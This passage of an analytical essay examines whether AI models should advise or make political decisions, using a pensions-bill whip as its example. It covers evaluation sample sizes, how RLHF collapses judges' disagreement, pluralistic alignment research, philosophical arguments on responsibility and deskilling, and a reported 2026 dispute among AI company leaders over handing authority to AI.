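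At 50 difficult votes a year, 235 cases would take almost five years, and the model would be obsolete long before the end. Scoring forecasts for individual members would be quicker. Four doubtful members on one bill influence one another and react to the same news, so they don't count as four separate cases. If the correlation between them is 0.3, they count as about two (4 ÷ 1.9 ≈ 2.1), so about 112 votes would be enough. That would still take one whip more than two years, but it would take less than a year if three parties took part. Scoring the probabilities would help further, because a 51% forecast and a 99% forecast get the same score in a right-or-wrong count.

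If the whip postponed votes at the same 15% rate as in the old file, the 235 new votes would include only about 35 postponements. With so few, the test could detect a gap of about 26 points in those cases but would probably miss a gap of 10 points.

Showing that the model is as good as the whip is also harder than showing that the material helped. Halving the difference to be detected quadruples the number of cases needed, so detecting a difference of 5 points takes about 940. *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents* (Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026) used 1,417 questions to detect very small differences between AI forecasters, but it could draw on past events from all over the world. The whip's cases come from one parliament, and some of its members will lose their seats before the test is over.

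## Disagreement about ends and responsibility for decisions

In the test for the whip, former whips from several parties are asked to rate each memo only on how well it serves the government's aim of passing the pensions bill. Without that instruction, their ratings would mix disagreements about what will happen with disagreements about what matters. For example, one former whip might think there is a 70% chance that Member B will rebel while another thinks 30%, and Thursday's vote will help to settle that. They might also disagree about whether the bill is worth years of resentment inside the party, which no vote count will settle.

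Most political arguments involve disagreement about both forecasts and ends. When two whips disagree, one way to separate these is to ask each to assume that the other's forecast is right. If each then recommends what the other originally recommended, they only disagreed about the forecast. If not, they probably want different things.

Evidence sometimes also changes what people want. A whip who spends a day with poor pensioners may come to care less about party unity, but no one can count on such a change. Vogler and Tillyris (2019), in *Arendt and Political Realism*, describe realist political theorists as holding that people won't agree about what is good or just even in ideal circumstances.

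### What training does with a split

Suppose 60% of judges prefer a memo that puts pension reform first, and 40% prefer one that puts party unity first. A reward model fitted to their choices scores the reform memo ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41 points higher, because that is the gap at which it predicts a 60% chance of someone choosing reform. A model trained only to maximize the reward model's score will put reform first every time, as it would if the judges had split 51 to 49.

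RLHF's penalty for drifting from the original model normally softens this. If that model gave each answer half the time, the ideal result depends on β, the strength of the training:

| β | How often the model puts reform first |
|---|---|
| 1 | 60% |
| 2 | 69% |
| 5 | 88% |
| 10 | 98% |

With β at 1, the model reproduces the judges' split, but a prime minister who asks once gets one answer, more or less at random, with no sign that 40% of the judges would have objected.

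The lead of 0.41 also doesn't show why the judges split. It would be the same if 40% of them had misread the memo, or if every judge was torn and would choose reform six times out of ten. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) similarly argues that training responds to disagreement by shrinking the gap between two scores and doesn't record it as uncertainty. According to *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), developers also filter out the questions on which judges disagree most, or give them less weight. The paper also says that some judges have no real preference and make one up when asked. Filtering is reasonable in those cases, but in political advice it would also remove many of the questions that people most need advice about.

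Some judges would accept either memo. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) give the example of Malaysia's year of independence, which could be 1957, when Malaya became independent, or 1963, when Malaysia was formed. They asked 20 Malaysians to mark answers to questions about local life as acceptable or not. Three people judged three answers to each question. On 79% of the 107 questions, at least two answers each had the approval of at least two judges, so picking a single winner would have discarded an answer that most of the judges accepted.

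That figure is weaker evidence than it looks. The participants approved 65% of all the answers, and approving that share at random would have produced the same pattern in about 80% of the questions. Their written reasons are better evidence, because some participants defended the discarded answers on coherent practical or cultural grounds.

In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rate answers to questions involving gender, then trained models on the ratings. Gender is a political subject, although the answers weren't political advice. On 85.3% of the answers, the raters differed by at least one point on a five-point scale. Training on every individual rating reduced toxic language about 53% more than training on the majority's rating did. Keeping all the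 ratings may also have given the models more to learn from, so the gain might not come entirely from preserving the disagreement.

### Keeping the disagreement visible

Developers could train a separate model for each outlook. Ali and colleagues did this with liberals' and conservatives' ratings, and the models behaved differently. But people within each group also disagreed. Agreement about toxicity was 0.39 among liberals and 0.33 among conservatives, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. A "conservative model" therefore averages out the disagreements among conservatives.

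Developers may not need to know which camp each judge belongs to. *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback* (2026) is about learning different people's preferences from anonymous judges.

Separate models for different political outlooks would suit party whips, since a government whip has no use for advice aimed at defeating the government's bill. But the models can't settle which outlook the government should act on. A prime minister who chose the model built around the government's outlook would also hear fewer arguments against going ahead.

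Alternatively, a single model could state the disagreement, saying that the prime minister should go ahead if reform matters most and postpone if unity does. But the prime minister asked for a recommendation, and this answer does not give one. It also makes it easy to avoid hard questions of fact, for example by reporting that opinions differ about whether B will rebel instead of forecasting whether B will.

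A model could also report the spread of views, for instance that 60% of former whips would go ahead. This keeps the minority view visible, but the number depends on who was asked and leaves out their reasons. Busy readers may mistake 60% support for a 60% chance of being right.

All of these options leave open whose views should count. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, argues that judges can stand in for a system's designers, provide evidence about a fact, or have authority to settle a question because they represent the public. Former whips can provide good evidence about how B will vote, and averaging their forecasts makes sense because their errors partly cancel. But averaging their views on how to weigh pensions against party unity does not correct any error, and a whip who has counted votes for twenty years has no more right to settle that question than a pensioner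 does.

Coyne recommends splitting the training into parts and choosing different judges for each. Former whips could judge the forecasts in a memo, while elected leaders or a representative group of citizens judged its aims. Even with a vote by a representative group, the same 40% could lose on every question in a reward model. Coyne notes that people have more reason to accept a majority's decision when they have other chances to be in the majority. Members of a parliament who lose on pensions, for example, may win on housing.

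Coyne also warns of "responsibility laundering", in which a company says that experts or the public shaped its model while keeping most of the control. A company could do this by dismissing judges who disagreed with its staff too often.

### Judging from other people's standpoints

Vogler and Tillyris think the realists have said too little about how people judge well when they disagree about ends, and they turn to the political thinker Hannah Arendt. Drawing on Kant, Arendt held that a person judges a public question by imagining how it looks from the positions of people who are absent, and that the judgment improves as the person considers more positions. The person thinks the question through from each position and then reaches a view of their own, without adopting those people's opinions or counting how many hold each one.

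A prime minister judging the pensions bill in this way would consider the positions of a widow who lives on the state pension, a 25-year-old who will pay for it, and Member B, who has to seek votes from both at the next election. Fitting a reward model to pooled choices roughly amounts to counting how many people chose each option, which Arendt ruled out.

A language model could help with the imagining because it has trained on a lot of writing by people in all these positions, but it could also get them wrong. When Lamparth and colleagues had older models invent discussions among security advisers, the simulated advisers hardly disagreed. The whip's office should ask some real pensioners and young workers whether they recognize themselves in what the model writes.

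A model is less suited to the last step because it has no personal stake in the result, such as a pension, and no constituents to answer to. Arendt's judge, by contrast, reaches a view as one citizen among others, who can argue back and will live with the result.

### The argument from responsibility

This suggests an objection that doesn't depend on how skilled the model is:

1. Only someone answerable for a political decision may make it.
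2. A model is not answerable.

Therefore even a model with perfect judgment would not be entitled to make political decisions.

In *Against Moral Deference*, an article in an undergraduate philosophy journal, Yang (2026) defends something like premise 2. Following Aristotle, Yang holds that responsible agents must control what they do and know what they are doing. An advanced machine might have enough control, because it could weigh its options and revise its plans. But Yang argues that it wouldn't fully know what it was doing, because seeing what matters morally requires properly formed feelings such as fear, pity and shame.

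This is a shaky basis for premise 2 in politics, since voters can remove a minister who has never felt pity. A simpler basis is that a prime minister can be forced to resign or voted out, and cares about that. A model can explain a decision to parliament, perhaps better than the prime minister could, but it has no office to lose. Voters who wanted it switched off would have to put pressure on the people who installed it, and those people would answer for its decisions.

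Premise 1 is too strict. Parliaments already use formulas to raise pensions in line with prices. Nobody makes a fresh decision each year, but legislators answer for the formula and can repeal it. A government could let a model schedule minor bills on the same terms. The same reasoning wouldn't justify letting a model take a country to war, because nobody can undo a war after it has started.

The usual reply to the argument is that advising differs from deciding. On the pensions bill, the whip advises the prime minister, who decides, so a model could take over the whip's role without making any political decision. In Aristotle's terms, the model would supply understanding and leave command to the prime minister.

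Critics can answer that advice becomes a decision if the leader always follows it. Agreement alone doesn't prove that the model is deciding, because a good leader and a good adviser will often agree. The prime minister can check more reliably by writing down a choice before reading the model's memo. Suppose the two differ on 30 of 200 votes. If the prime minister switches to the model's view all 30 times, the model is in effect deciding those votes. If the prime minister switches 18 times and can explain each switch to parliament without mentioning the model, he or she is still deciding.

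A prime minister who always switched would remain formally answerable and could still lose the next election. But voters would then have punished someone for decisions that person didn't understand, and the next prime minister might use the same model.

### Losing the habit of judging

Leaders need their own judgment to refuse bad advice, and they may lose that judgment if they stop using it. Eisikovits and Feldman (2022) make this argument about everyday life in *AI and Phronesis*. ("Phronesis" is Aristotle's word for practical wisdom.) In Aristotle's account, people become generous by repeatedly judging how much to give, to whom and when. Eisikovits and Feldman argue that as AI takes over decisions about hiring, loans and policing, people will get less practice at making such judgments and lose the habit, even if the AI's decisions are fairer than theirs.

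Eisikovits and Feldman compare this with the case of Lois Forer, a Pennsylvania judge. A man who had lost his job and panicked about feeding his family robbed a taxi driver with a toy gun. Forer gave him less than the minimum sentence and let him work during the day. After a higher court insisted on the minimum, she imposed it and then resigned. Rules, not AI, had restricted her judgment, but Eisikovits and Feldman expect AI to be just as demoralizing for officials.

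They consider the objection that better outcomes for people whom officials have treated badly matter more than giving officials practice at judging. They reply that people value being able to judge, and that someone who loses the skill at work may also lose it at home. For loans, the objection seems stronger than the reply, since an applicant shouldn't have to accept a worse decision for the sake of a bank clerk's moral education. The objection is weaker in politics, because the people losing the skill would be the ones who had to notice the model's mistakes.

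Yang replies that Eisikovits and Feldman assume people will let machines decide. If machines can't bear responsibility, people will still bear it, which gives them a reason to keep thinking. But fear of blame can also encourage people to defer to the model. A prime minister who overrules it and loses the vote looks reckless, while one who followed it can say that the best available adviser recommended going ahead.

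Eisikovits and Feldman don't measure any loss of skill, but medicine offers some evidence of it. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help doctors spot growths during colonoscopies. In colonoscopies done without the AI, doctors found a potentially precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before the clinics introduced it and in 22.4% afterwards. The study wasn't a randomized trial, so differences between the patients may explain part of the fall. Spotting a growth on a screen is also a much narrower skill than political judgment.

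Junior whips learn by miscounting and having a senior whip correct them. If a model did the counting, in twenty years the party might have nobody who could write the note about B's silence or notice after an election that the model was still describing the old members.

### The dispute of November 2026

In November 2026, leaders of AI companies argued publicly about handing decisions to AI. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, drew on unnamed sources to report for Axios that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent AI. The report also quoted Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying in February that in "life-critical, safety-critical cases, we really want to turn it over". Amodei had also said there would be many cases where people should stay in charge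 even if they made worse decisions. Anthropic replied that he has often argued for human control and that it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called a gradual handover a "terrible idea". On November 30, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, but insisted that the company must keep building smarter AI.

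Amodei had answered on the day of the Axios report. He called it absurd to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will, and wrote that no gain in efficiency or security would justify giving up legitimacy or self-determination. Constantin (2026) reported in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* that he too called handing government to AI "a terrible idea", but distinguished it from letting AI complete a task such as driving a car or designing a drug, about which he had mixed views. He accused rivals of repeating slogans about human control without changing their products, and Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, agreed with him on that point. Axios stood by its report, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) noted that he didn't address his earlier remarks.

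In their public statements, Amodei, Altman and Wang all oppose letting AI govern. Amodei's distinction between governing and completing a task is useful, but political advice doesn't fall clearly on either side. Recommending whether to hold a vote is a task, but a model that did this for every bill, for a prime minister who always agreed, would be doing much of the governing.
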